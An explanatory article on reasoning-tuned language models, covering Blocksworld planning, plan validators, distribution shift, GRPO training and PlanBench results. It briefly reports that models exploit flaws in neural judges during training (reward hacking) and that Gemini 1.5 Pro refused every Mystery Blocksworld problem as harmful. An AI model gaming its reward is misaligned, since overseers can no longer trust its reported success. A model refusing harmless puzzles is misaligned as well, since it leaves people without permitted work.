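# Reasoning-tuned language models: planning, self-verification and brittleness under distribution shift

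## What reasoning models, plans and distribution shift are

A reasoning-tuned language model, or reasoning model, is a large language model trained further to write out intermediate steps before it answers. People use these models for mathematics, programming and office work that takes many steps. Such work requires planning, which means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a goal. It goes better if the model can also check its own steps, which is called self-verification. Researchers often test both abilities by altering the problems, because a model can do well on problems that resemble its training material but fail on others that look no harder to a person. A distribution shift is a difference between the training problems and the test problems, and a model is brittle if a small shift makes it fail.

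### From next-token prediction to reasoning traces

A language model takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To generate an answer, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end. The pick usually involves chance, so the model can answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly another.

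The text a user supplies, called the prompt, has a large influence on the model's output. A prompt can include a demonstration, which is a worked example for the model to imitate. Most prompts in *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a collection of planning tests, give the rules of a small world, one problem with its solution, and then a second problem without one. A likely continuation is a solution to the second problem in the same format. A prompt with one demonstration is called "one-shot", and a prompt with none is called "zero-shot". Demonstrations do not change the model itself, and they influence only the response to the prompt that contains them.

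In 2022 researchers found that a model often did better on problems with several steps if the prompt asked it to think step by step. Each step the model writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one, so intermediate results stay available. The first reasoning models arrived on 12 September 2024, when the American company OpenAI released an early version of o1. The developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described them as a specialised extension of the step-by-step trick. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes a model that learned through reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before it responds. For reasoning models, this training typically rewards the model's own attempts when an automatic check finds the answer correct. The text before the answer is called the reasoning trace. OpenAI hid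 o1's raw traces and showed users summaries written by a model, which limited what outsiders could study. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, with traces that anyone could read.

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the ongoing dispute over whether a trace amounts to reasoning. A plan has the advantage that it either works or fails, regardless of which side is right.

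### What counts as a plan

In planning research, a state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, such as "block B is on the table". Any fact missing from the set counts as false. A classical planning problem consists of a domain, an initial state $I$ and a goal $G$. The domain lists the possible kinds of fact and the available actions, and the goal lists the facts that must hold at the end. "Classical" means that the initial state is fully known and each action has exactly one outcome.

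Every action $a$ comes with preconditions $pre(a)$, the facts that must be true before anyone can carry it out. Its effects are the facts it makes true, $add(a)$, and the facts it makes false, $del(a)$. The action is executable in state $s$ only if $pre(a) \subseteq s$, and executing it produces the state

$$s' = (s \setminus del(a)) \cup add(a).$$

A sequence of actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ is a valid plan if, starting from $s_0 = I$, each action can be executed in the state produced by the previous one, and the final state contains the goal, $G \subseteq s_n$.

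The usual notation for all this is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, date as a community standard to 1998. The action of putting a block down looks like this in PDDL, with `?ob` standing for any block:

```
(:action put-down
  :parameters (?ob)
  :precondition (holding ?ob)
  :effect (and (on-table ?ob) (clear ?ob) (arm-empty)
               (not (holding ?ob))))
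```

It comes from Blocksworld, an old test problem with a few blocks, a table large enough for all of them and a hand that can hold one block at a time. A block is clear if nothing rests on it and the hand isn't holding it. There are four actions:

| Action | Must be true before | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up x | x is on the table, x is clear, hand is empty | holding x | x is on the table, x is clear, hand is empty |
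| put down x | holding x | x is on the table, x is clear, hand is empty | holding x |
| unstack x from y | x is on y, x is clear, hand is empty | holding x, y is clear | x is on y, x is clear, hand is empty |
| stack x on y | holding x, y is clear | x is on y, x is clear, hand is empty | holding x, y is clear |

Take three blocks. C sits on A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, credit Allen Brown with proposing this problem and Gerald Sussman with making it popular. It became a classic because the two halves of the goal get in each other's way. If the planner starts with "A on B", it moves C aside and stacks A on B, and then has to take A off again to get B onto C. If it starts with "B on C", it buries A under two blocks. A plan that works has to interleave the two:

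| Step | Action | In the hand | On the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | nothing | C on A; B |
| 1 | unstack C from A | C | A; B |
| 2 | put down C | nothing | A; B; C |
| 3 | pick up B | B | A; C |
| 4 | stack B on C | nothing | A; B on C |
| 5 | pick up A | A | B on C |
| 6 | stack A on B | nothing | A on B on C |

Now suppose someone proposes the same plan without step 2: unstack C from A, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B. A plan validator catches the mistake, which is easy to miss at a glance, by working through the actions in order and tracking the state. The first action passes because C is on A, C is clear and the hand is empty. Afterwards the hand holds C. The second action, picking up B, requires an empty hand, so the plan is invalid.

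Most planning work uses the validator VAL, which Howey and colleagues first developed for an international planning competition whose entrants produced several thousand plans. Besides rejecting a flawed plan, VAL can report which action failed and which condition would have to change, in this case that the hand must be empty. It does not identify which action would empty the hand. A plan can also fail when every step is valid. A plan that stops after step 4 breaks no rule, but it leaves A on the table and half of the goal unmet.

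### Any plan or the shortest plan

A plan can be valid without being optimal. In an example from Valmeekam and colleagues, a yellow block sits on an orange one, a red block sits on a blue one, and the goal is to have the orange block on the red one. Four actions are enough: unstack yellow, put it down, pick up orange, and stack it on red. A language model used six because it also unnecessarily moved the red block from the blue one to the table. The validator correctly accepted this answer because the task was to find any valid plan. A separate test in the same collection asks for an optimal plan, which these six actions would fail.

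The two tasks differ greatly in difficulty. Gupta and Nau point out that moving all the blocks to the table and then building the required towers from the bottom up solves every solvable Blocksworld problem. The model did nearly this with the red block. If lifting a block and setting it down elsewhere counts as one move, this method needs at most $2m$ moves for $m$ blocks. A slightly more careful method, which moves a block straight to its final place whenever it can, takes at most twice as many moves as the shortest plan. This is because, if $q$ blocks already stand where they should, every plan needs at least $m - q$ moves and this method takes at most $2(m - q)$.

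Finding the shortest plan, by contrast, is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a program can check quickly. Gupta and Nau trace the difficulty to what they call deadlocks. Suppose block a is on c and block d is on e, but the goal is to have a on e and d on c. Neither a nor d can move directly to its final place, so one of them has to go on the table first. Moving one block to the table may resolve several deadlocks at once, so when many deadlocks overlap, it is hard to tell which blocks to move there. The three-block problem above contains no deadlock, and its shortest plan is easy to find. A score for "planning" therefore means little unless we know which of the two tasks the model had to do.

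### Checking by the model and checking by a program

In self-verification, a model checks its own steps or answer without outside help. Reasoning models do some of this inside the trace, by rechecking earlier lines. Researchers can also set it up as a loop of separate prompts. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, describe the usual version. A model proposes a solution, and a second prompt has the same model judge whether it is correct. If the model judges it incorrect, its criticism goes into a third prompt for another try. The loop ends when the model approves its answer or the tries run out.

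In the alternative arrangement, a program such as VAL performs the second step. Lean does the same for mathematical proofs. Such a program is a sound verifier if it accepts only correct answers. A program that rejected everything would be sound but useless, so a good verifier should also accept correct answers. A model that judges its own work can approve a flawed plan or reject a good one.

Even VAL may not be fully sound. In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) found bugs that made VAL accept some wrong plans and crash on some correct ones. They built a replacement and used a theorem prover to show that it follows the definition of a valid plan. I don't expect such bugs to matter much for the small, simple problems in most tests of language models.

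Checking a plan takes one pass through its actions, while finding one can take a long search. Stechly and colleagues doubt that this difference makes language models better at checking plans than at finding them. It applies to programs that actually carry out the check, and a language model may instead be doing something closer to retrieving text that resembles the case at hand.

### Five kinds of distribution shift

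A training distribution is the range of problems a model met in training and how often each kind appeared. Researchers usually test a model on problems from the same range that they held back from training. An out-of-distribution test uses problems that differ markedly from that range, and at least five kinds of difference are worth distinguishing.

The mildest shift is a change of names or wording. Valmeekam and colleagues include a version of Blocksworld called Mystery Blocksworld, in which picking up a block becomes "attack", unstacking becomes "feast" and an empty hand becomes "harmony". The three-block plan above would begin with "feast object c from object a". Researchers call this renaming obfuscation. The structure stays the same, and a conventional planning program treats both versions as the same problem.

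When the premises change, the right answer changes too. Suppose that after step 1 of the three-block plan, the hand drops block C onto B. The next step of the old plan, putting C down, is now impossible, so a model that repeats the familiar solution fails. In other tests, the changed premise leaves the problem with no answer.

A problem is larger in size when its solution needs more steps than any solution in training. Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, give the example of a robot that has learned to place one block on another and must now clear a table and build a four-block pyramid. They distinguish the number of steps from the length of the input. A three-line logic puzzle may take many steps, while a long row of identical letters can be trivial to process.

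A new kind of task has different rules and needs different methods. For example, a model trained only on algebra problems might have to route packages between cities by truck and aeroplane, as in another part of PlanBench.

Finally, the interface can change while the task stays the same. A model that acts on a computer depends on a harness, the software that gives it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists changes such as a database returning its fields in a different order, or renamed parameters in a tool.

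Real tests often mix these. Shift is also hard to confirm, because companies rarely disclose their training data and outsiders have to infer what it contains. Freshly generated problems are less likely to have appeared in that data, but it may still have included thousands of similar ones.

### What it means for success to be stable

A model's success on a task is stable if it holds across repeated runs, rewordings that keep the meaning, and new instances of equal difficulty, so a single correct answer is not enough to establish any of these.

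*pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. It rises with every extra attempt, while the probability that all $k$ attempts are correct falls. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) calculates both for a model that succeeds 70% of the time on a flight-rebooking task. Over three attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.3^3$, or about 97%, and the chance of three successes is $0.7^3$, or 34.3%. One success in three may be enough if a sound verifier can pick out the correct attempt. The chance that every attempt succeeds matters more when the model changes a traveller's booking directly, because the traveller can't choose among attempts afterwards.

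The calculation assumes the same 70% chance on every run. An average of 70% over many tasks could also come from a model that always solves the same seven tasks in ten and never solves the other three. To distinguish these cases, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and compute $(2p - 1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 0 for a task solved in half the runs and 1 for a task solved every time or failed every time, so consistency alone is not enough for stable success.

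"Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" should lead to the same action. The score for rewording is accuracy on the paraphrased tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. A model that drops from 80% to 60% would score 0.75.

A new problem instance may also be harder than the original, so a fair comparison has to control for difficulty. In Blocksworld, this means fixing at least the number of blocks and the length of the shortest plan, and changing only the arrangement. A model's success is unstable if it solves one six-step problem but fails on another with the same number of blocks. If it solves every six-step problem and fails only on much longer ones, such as those with thirty steps, its success may be stable up to some problem size.

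## How reasoning training works and what it adds

A reasoning model starts as a base model, which has only learned to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers then train it further in two ways. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and the training makes attempts like the correct ones more likely. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates given solutions token by token. Both can raise scores in mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do some of the time.

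### One step of reinforcement learning

Most RLVR uses the algorithm group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the de facto choice. DeepSeek used it for R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 trained without supervised fine-tuning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. At each training step, the model receives 32 questions and writes 16 attempts at each. The model is prompted to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another.

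A program then scores the attempts. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code on test cases. Attempts that use the tags properly earn a second reward of equal weight. Nothing scores the reasoning itself, although some later training schemes also reward a model for assessing its own answers accurately. The team did not use another neural network to score the reasoning tasks, because models exploit flaws in such a judge during long training runs, a problem called reward hacking.

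Next, GRPO compares each attempt with the others at the same question. If $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ and there are $G$ attempts, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

If only the first of four attempts is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, and their mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the success and 0.0625 for each failure. These average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.433. The success therefore has an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 \approx 1.73$, and each failure has an advantage of $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$.

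Finally, the training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so a useless or mistaken line in a successful attempt also becomes more likely. To keep the changes small, the training caps how much one update can gain from changing an attempt's probability and penalizes the model for moving away from an earlier copy of itself. The updated model then writes new attempts at new questions.

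The advantages depend on how many attempts in the group succeed:

| Correct attempts out of 4 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

A rare success is strongly reinforced. If one attempt out of 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.87. But if every attempt fails, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that such a question contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. Hard questions often have no successful attempts. If a model has a 2%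 chance of success per attempt, all 16 attempts fail with probability $0.98^{16}$, or about 72%. If it has no realistic chance, it learns nothing from the question however long the training runs.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove that rewarding a model only for its answers improves its reasoning on average, as long as sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose 30% of a model's traces are sound, and that sound traces end in the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 20% of the time. In a large group of attempts, the average advantage is then about 1.00 for sound traces and −0.43 for flawed ones, so sound reasoning becomes more common. However, about a third of the rewarded attempts in this example contain flawed reasoning. If a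 flawed shortcut works especially well on the training questions, that condition fails and training reinforces the shortcut.

### Learning from another model's traces

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on questions with complete reasoning traces and answers, and each update makes the next token of the given trace more likely. The model doesn't have to solve anything itself, so it can learn from a solution it would almost never have produced. When the traces come from a stronger model, researchers call this distillation, with the stronger model as teacher and the weaker one as student. DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, using 800,000 samples, according to the longer version of DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

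R1 went through both kinds of training. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning. It then fine-tuned the model again, this time also on writing and other general tasks, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. The extra stages made the model far easier to use but added little to its competition mathematics. On a test of following formatting instructions, R1 scored 83.3%, up from R1-Zero's 46.6%. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a set of 30 competition problems for high-school students, R1-Zero averaged 77.9% and R1 79.8%.

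### What appeared during R1-Zero's training

R1-Zero's base model solved 15.6% of the AIME problems per attempt, so it started with many successes to learn from. Over 10,400 training steps, this rose to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. On MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels, accuracy at the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%, while the three easiest levels quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there.

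The traces also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands over the course of training, although training did not directly reward length. Wen and colleagues suggest that if long traces reach the right answer more often than short ones, GRPO reinforces them for the same reason that it reinforces sound ones.

DeepSeek also looked for signs that the model was rechecking its work by counting ten words chosen by three people, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". The count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. In one trace from an intermediate version, the model stops halfway through an equation with nested square roots, writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and starts again from the original equation. Guo and colleagues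 present this as a strategy the model developed without anyone teaching it.

The word counts support a weaker conclusion, because longer traces contain more words of every kind, and the surge in "wait" came at about the time the team doubled the maximum length of an attempt, at step 8,200. A count also doesn't measure how often a recheck found a real error. The rise in accuracy is much stronger evidence that the training worked, but it doesn't show whether R1-Zero could solve problems beyond its base model's ability. Guo and colleagues themselves write that pretrained models have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning and that the training unlocks it.

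### Many attempts at the same problem

To find out what a base model can do at all, researchers give it many attempts and calculate pass@k. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

A model that succeeds on 2% of its attempts at a problem has a pass@100, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, of $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. A single attempt would probably not show that the model can solve the problem. To estimate pass@k, researchers draw $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones and compute $1 - \binom{n-c}{k} / \binom{n}{k}$, the chance that a random selection of $k$ from those attempts includes a success. They then average over all the problems in a test.

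Because pass@k is averaged over problems, a model can improve at $k = 1$ and get worse at $k = 100$. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems in one attempt. Training raises the chance to 80% on 60 of them and lowers it to zero on the other 40. Then pass@1 rises from 2% to 48%, while pass@100 falls from 87% to 60%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models with RLVR-trained versions, mainly from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, plus Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. On six mathematics tests, the trained versions led at small $k$ and the base models overtook them as $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion base model led by about 9 points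 at $k = 128$. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on part of Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, and tested it along the way on held-back Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, a sample of 500 MATH problems:

| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
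| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The gain on a single attempt is large, while the loss at 256 attempts starts small and grows with further training. On MATH500, the trained model was still slightly ahead at 256 attempts after 150 steps. Models trained with three of the six RLVR algorithms that the team compared (PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++) also slightly beat the base model at 256 attempts on both tests. There is therefore stronger evidence that the training fails to widen the range of problems a model can solve than that it always narrows that range.

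Other checks support this. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though this check covered only two problems. The trained model may solve fewer problems because its attempts are less varied. Yue and colleagues made its choice of tokens more random until the variety matched the base model's, which helped a little but didn't close the gap. A Qwen model distilled from R1, by contrast, beat its base model at every value of $k$.

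These results matter less to someone who needs one good answer. If a plan validator can pick out the one success in 256 attempts, a base model sampled many times may compete with a reasoning model. Without a validator, the more relevant result is the increase from 10% to 28% on a single attempt.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k also counts lucky answers as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would find the right one within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Wen and colleagues argue that much of base models' success at large $k$ comes from lucky answers. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct.

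They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for $k$ up to 1,024. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from R1 judged each trace several times. By ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one and then passed it, as Yue and colleagues had found. By CoT-Pass@K, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $k$. The 2025 problems are the better evidence because they appeared after the base model's training data ended. The lead was much less clear on MATH500 and on a set of 2023 competition problems, which the base model solved with sound reasoning within a few tries. Minerva showed no improvement, possibly because the training had covered only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

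Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and removed AIME problems that the base model could sometimes guess without reasoning. The curves still crossed. They also read the traces behind rare successes. On the hardest AIME problems, the base model had at least one sound trace for five of six (excluding one unclear case), and the trained model had at least one for four of six.

But such checks are hard to do well. One of the two base-model solutions that Yue and colleagues print as examples of correct reasoning contains two errors that cancel out. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of the listed items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then calculates 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. The method is sound and the final answer, 73, is right, but a strict judge would reject the trace. The same trace also shows that a model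 can recheck its work without reinforcement learning, since the base model had earlier got a negative number of residents, noted that this was impossible and started again.

Luck cannot fully explain why base models overtook their trained versions, because this also happened in programming, where a wrong solution almost never passes a full set of tests by accident. The judge in the CoT-Pass@K experiment can also make mistakes, and the main comparison involved only one trained model. Still, the experiment shows that RLVR can make reasoning sounder as well as make correct answers more frequent. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, after 180 steps the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

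### Questions gained and questions lost

An average can hide which questions a model has gained or lost, so Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, compared models question by question on mathematics, programming, science, factual questions and logic puzzles. They allowed up to 8,192 attempts per question in mathematics and up to 16,384 on some puzzles. They mainly studied ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had gone through unusually long reinforcement learning.

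The second version of ProRL and its starting model both solved 2,388 of the questions at least once, and neither solved 793. ProRL solved 48 that the starting model did not, and failed to solve 175 that the starting model did. Every model the team tested lost more questions than it gained, though often only a few more. A 14-billion-parameter model from the AceReason-Nemotron series gained 8 questions and lost 23, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus gained 16 and lost 23.

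These counts depend on the number of attempts. A model with a one in 10,000 chance of solving a question on each attempt will solve it at least once in 8,192 attempts about 56% of the time, so the question could look "lost" by chance even if the training changed nothing. But chance would produce gains as often as losses, so it can't easily explain a split of 175 to 48.

A language model also gives some probability, however tiny, to every possible sequence of tokens, so no training can add a solution that was strictly impossible before. The two sides can still disagree about whether RLVR turns solutions that no realistic number of attempts would find into solutions that the model finds regularly. Wu and colleagues found a few cases of this. On three kinds of puzzle, including one about colouring a graph of 20 points, ProRL kept its lead over the starting model at the largest number of attempts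 they tried. More often, training made the model more likely to find solutions that were already within reach. On another graph-colouring test, ProRL solved 96% of the puzzles on a single attempt and the starting model solved 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% on one attempt and the starting model 4%, but after 1,024 attempts ProRL reached only 30% and the starting model 40%.

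ProRL applied reinforcement learning to a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained on traces from R1, a far stronger model. This earlier training may have left less for the reinforcement learning to add.

In a separate comparison that avoids this complication, the team trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, one with supervised fine-tuning and the other with DAPO. On Minerva, the DAPO model scored 40.8% with a single attempt per question, and the fine-tuned model scored 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model solved 66.9% of the questions, the original model 63.2% and the DAPO model 55.2%. Across six mathematics tests, fine-tuning never reduced the number of questions solved within 256 attempts, while DAPO reduced it on four and increased it on two.

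Wu and colleagues measured this narrowing in the answers themselves. They sampled 32 answers per question and calculated their entropy, which is zero when all the answers agree and grows as they spread out. ProRL's training raised average accuracy from 54.5% to 65.4% and cut this entropy from 1.30 to 0.66. The model's choice of individual tokens became slightly more varied, so traces that differ more in wording can still converge on fewer answers.

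### Changes inside the network

If fine-tuning on traces adds something that reinforcement learning doesn't, the difference might be visible inside the network. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for it in attention heads, the hundreds of components that bring information from earlier tokens to the one the model is processing. They contrasted typical openings of a reasoning trace ("Okay, so I have this problem") with typical openings from the model before reasoning training, and identified the network connections that contributed most to the difference. They counted a head as emergent if it was part of this set after training but not before.

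In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, supervised fine-tuning on traces produced many emergent heads. About half appeared within the first 100 steps, and most of them lasted to the end. GRPO on the same problems activated only a few at a time, which came and went as the reward rose and fell, leaving a small final set. Park and colleagues take this to mean that GRPO mostly reorganises what the model already has, in line with Yue and colleagues. But when they repeated the experiment on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which started out weaker at mathematics, GRPO activated many more heads, much as supervised fine-tuning does.

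The function of the emergent heads is also uncertain. If they carry out the reasoning, switching them off should lower the scores. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, switching off five to ten of them lowered all four test scores, including AIME 2024 from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. In the 7-billion-parameter version, doing the same raised three of the four scores, including AIME 2024 from 40.0% to 53.3%. The method starts from differences in how answers begin, so some of these heads may control the style of a trace more than the quality of its reasoning.

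Park and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B also count against a separate reasoning mechanism. Users can turn the model's reasoning trace on or off, and it scores 80.0% on AIME 2024 with the trace and 30.0% without it. But Park and colleagues found no attention heads that were active only when the trace was on. The model seems to use largely the same components either way, and the trace gives them intermediate results to work with.

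### Combining traces with reinforcement learning

In 2026, researchers tried to get past the limit by combining the two kinds of training. Cai and colleagues wanted to address groups in which every attempt fails. They gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find the problems at the edge of its ability. A stronger model then wrote structured solutions to ten problems that the first model solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it just failed to solve within 256. The researchers trained the first model to imitate these 20 solutions, then trained it with ordinary GRPO. They repeated the cycle three times, each time measuring which problems were at the edge of the model's ability.

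They tested this on five models with 7 to 8 billion weights from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, using AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Ordinary RLVR lowered the average pass@256 by 0.5 points relative to the starting models, which agrees with the earlier findings. The combined method raised it by 9.8 points and also improved pass@1 in all five models.

So few traces can hardly have taught the models much mathematics directly. More likely, they taught approaches that let the models occasionally solve some problems that had been out of reach, and GRPO could then reinforce those successes. The new approaches came from a stronger model, so the result fits the view that reinforcement learning alone mostly strengthens abilities a model already has. It also suggests that the limit on what reinforcement learning can teach depends on the starting model and the training problems. Other experiments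 have found that it can teach whole families of tasks that the base model never solved. The pass@k comparisons of RLVR-trained models with their starting models stop at 32 billion weights, so they don't establish where the limit lies for the much larger models of late 2026.

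## Planning when the rules are written down

Planning tests also measure what reasoning training adds. In the basic test, a model is given the complete rules of a small world and a problem to solve in it, and writes a plan. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 solved about a third of such problems when they involved stacking three to five blocks, and almost none when the rules used misleading names. By 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more competition-level problems than any of three leading planning programs, and it did nearly as well when random strings replaced the names. But reasoning models from 2025 still fail at easy tasks when researchers deliberately search for names that confuse them.

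### PlanBench and its early results

In the PlanBench tests of Valmeekam and colleagues, one program generates random problems in PDDL, and the conventional planner Fast Downward finds a reference solution for each. Templates turn every fact and action into an English phrase, so the model might read that a red block is on a blue one. The model lists its actions one per line, another program converts them back into PDDL, and the plan validator VAL checks them. The main set has 600 Blocksworld problems whose shortest plans take between 2 and 16 steps. A smaller set covers Logistics, the package-delivery domain.

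Two of the eight kinds of test require a plan, either any valid one or an optimal one. The others cover related skills, such as checking a finished plan, predicting the state after a series of actions, or making a new plan after an unexpected event. GPT-4 found a valid plan for 34.3% of the 600 problems and an optimal one for 33%. It predicted the resulting state correctly only 31.8% of the time. This may explain many of its planning failures, because a planner that loses track of the state can't tell which actions are possible next. In another test, GPT-4 was given a solved example and then the same problem with the parts of the goal in a different order. Copying the example's plan would have been enough, but GPT-4 was correct in only 76.8% of cases.

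Mystery Blocksworld states its rules just as completely, but replaces the words about blocks with misleading ones. The action "attack" (pick up) requires "province object", "planet object" and "harmony" to be true, and it makes "pain object" true. GPT-4 solved 26 of the 600 problems, or 4.3%. With random strings in place of the misleading words, it solved 12, or 2%. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's success on the ordinary version came more from matching familiar patterns than from reasoning about the rules.

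Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, added a translation of the mystery names to the prompt, but this hardly helped GPT-4, which still solved only 10% of the problems. They also tested newer models without reasoning training. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, did best on ordinary Blocksworld, solving 62.6%, but none of these models reached 5% on the mystery version. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer any of the mystery problems because it classed them as harmful.

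### What o1-preview could and couldn't do

OpenAI's o1-preview was the first model to make real progress on the mystery version. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, tested it and the cheaper o1-mini on the original problems and on several harder sets:

| Test | Problems | o1-preview | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 600 | 97.8% | 56.6% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 600 | 52.8% | 19.1% |
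| Blocksworld with random names | 600 | 37.3% | 3.5% |
| Logistics | 200 | 94% | not tested |
| Logistics with random names | 200 | 52% | not tested |
| Blocksworld, 20 to 40 steps | 110 | 23.6% | 0.9% |
| Sokoban | 55 | 12.7% | 10.9% |

The random names were new, so o1-preview can't have learned them from copies of PlanBench on the internet. It scored 15 points lower on them, possibly because it had seen the original mystery names in training, or because the researchers also switched from English sentences to PDDL notation for this test.

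The longer Blocksworld problems had 6 to 20 blocks and ordinary names. Most of the ones o1-preview solved needed fewer than 28 steps, so its near-perfect score on small problems didn't carry over to larger ones. The model also seemed to have a cap on its hidden reasoning, because the number of reasoning tokens stopped rising as problems got longer. A higher cap might have improved the score, though later models also fail on puzzles that are long enough. In Sokoban, where a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them, a single bad move can make the problem unsolvable.

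Valmeekam and colleagues also gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld problems with impossible goals. It identified 27% of them as unsolvable, returned an empty plan for 19%, and wrote a full plan for the other 54%. With random names, it identified only 16% and wrongly declared 11.5% of solvable problems impossible.

Fast Downward solved all the standard Blocksworld and Logistics problems in about an eighth of a second each on a personal computer. o1-preview averaged 40 seconds on an ordinary Blocksworld problem, and running it on 100 problems cost about $42, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4.

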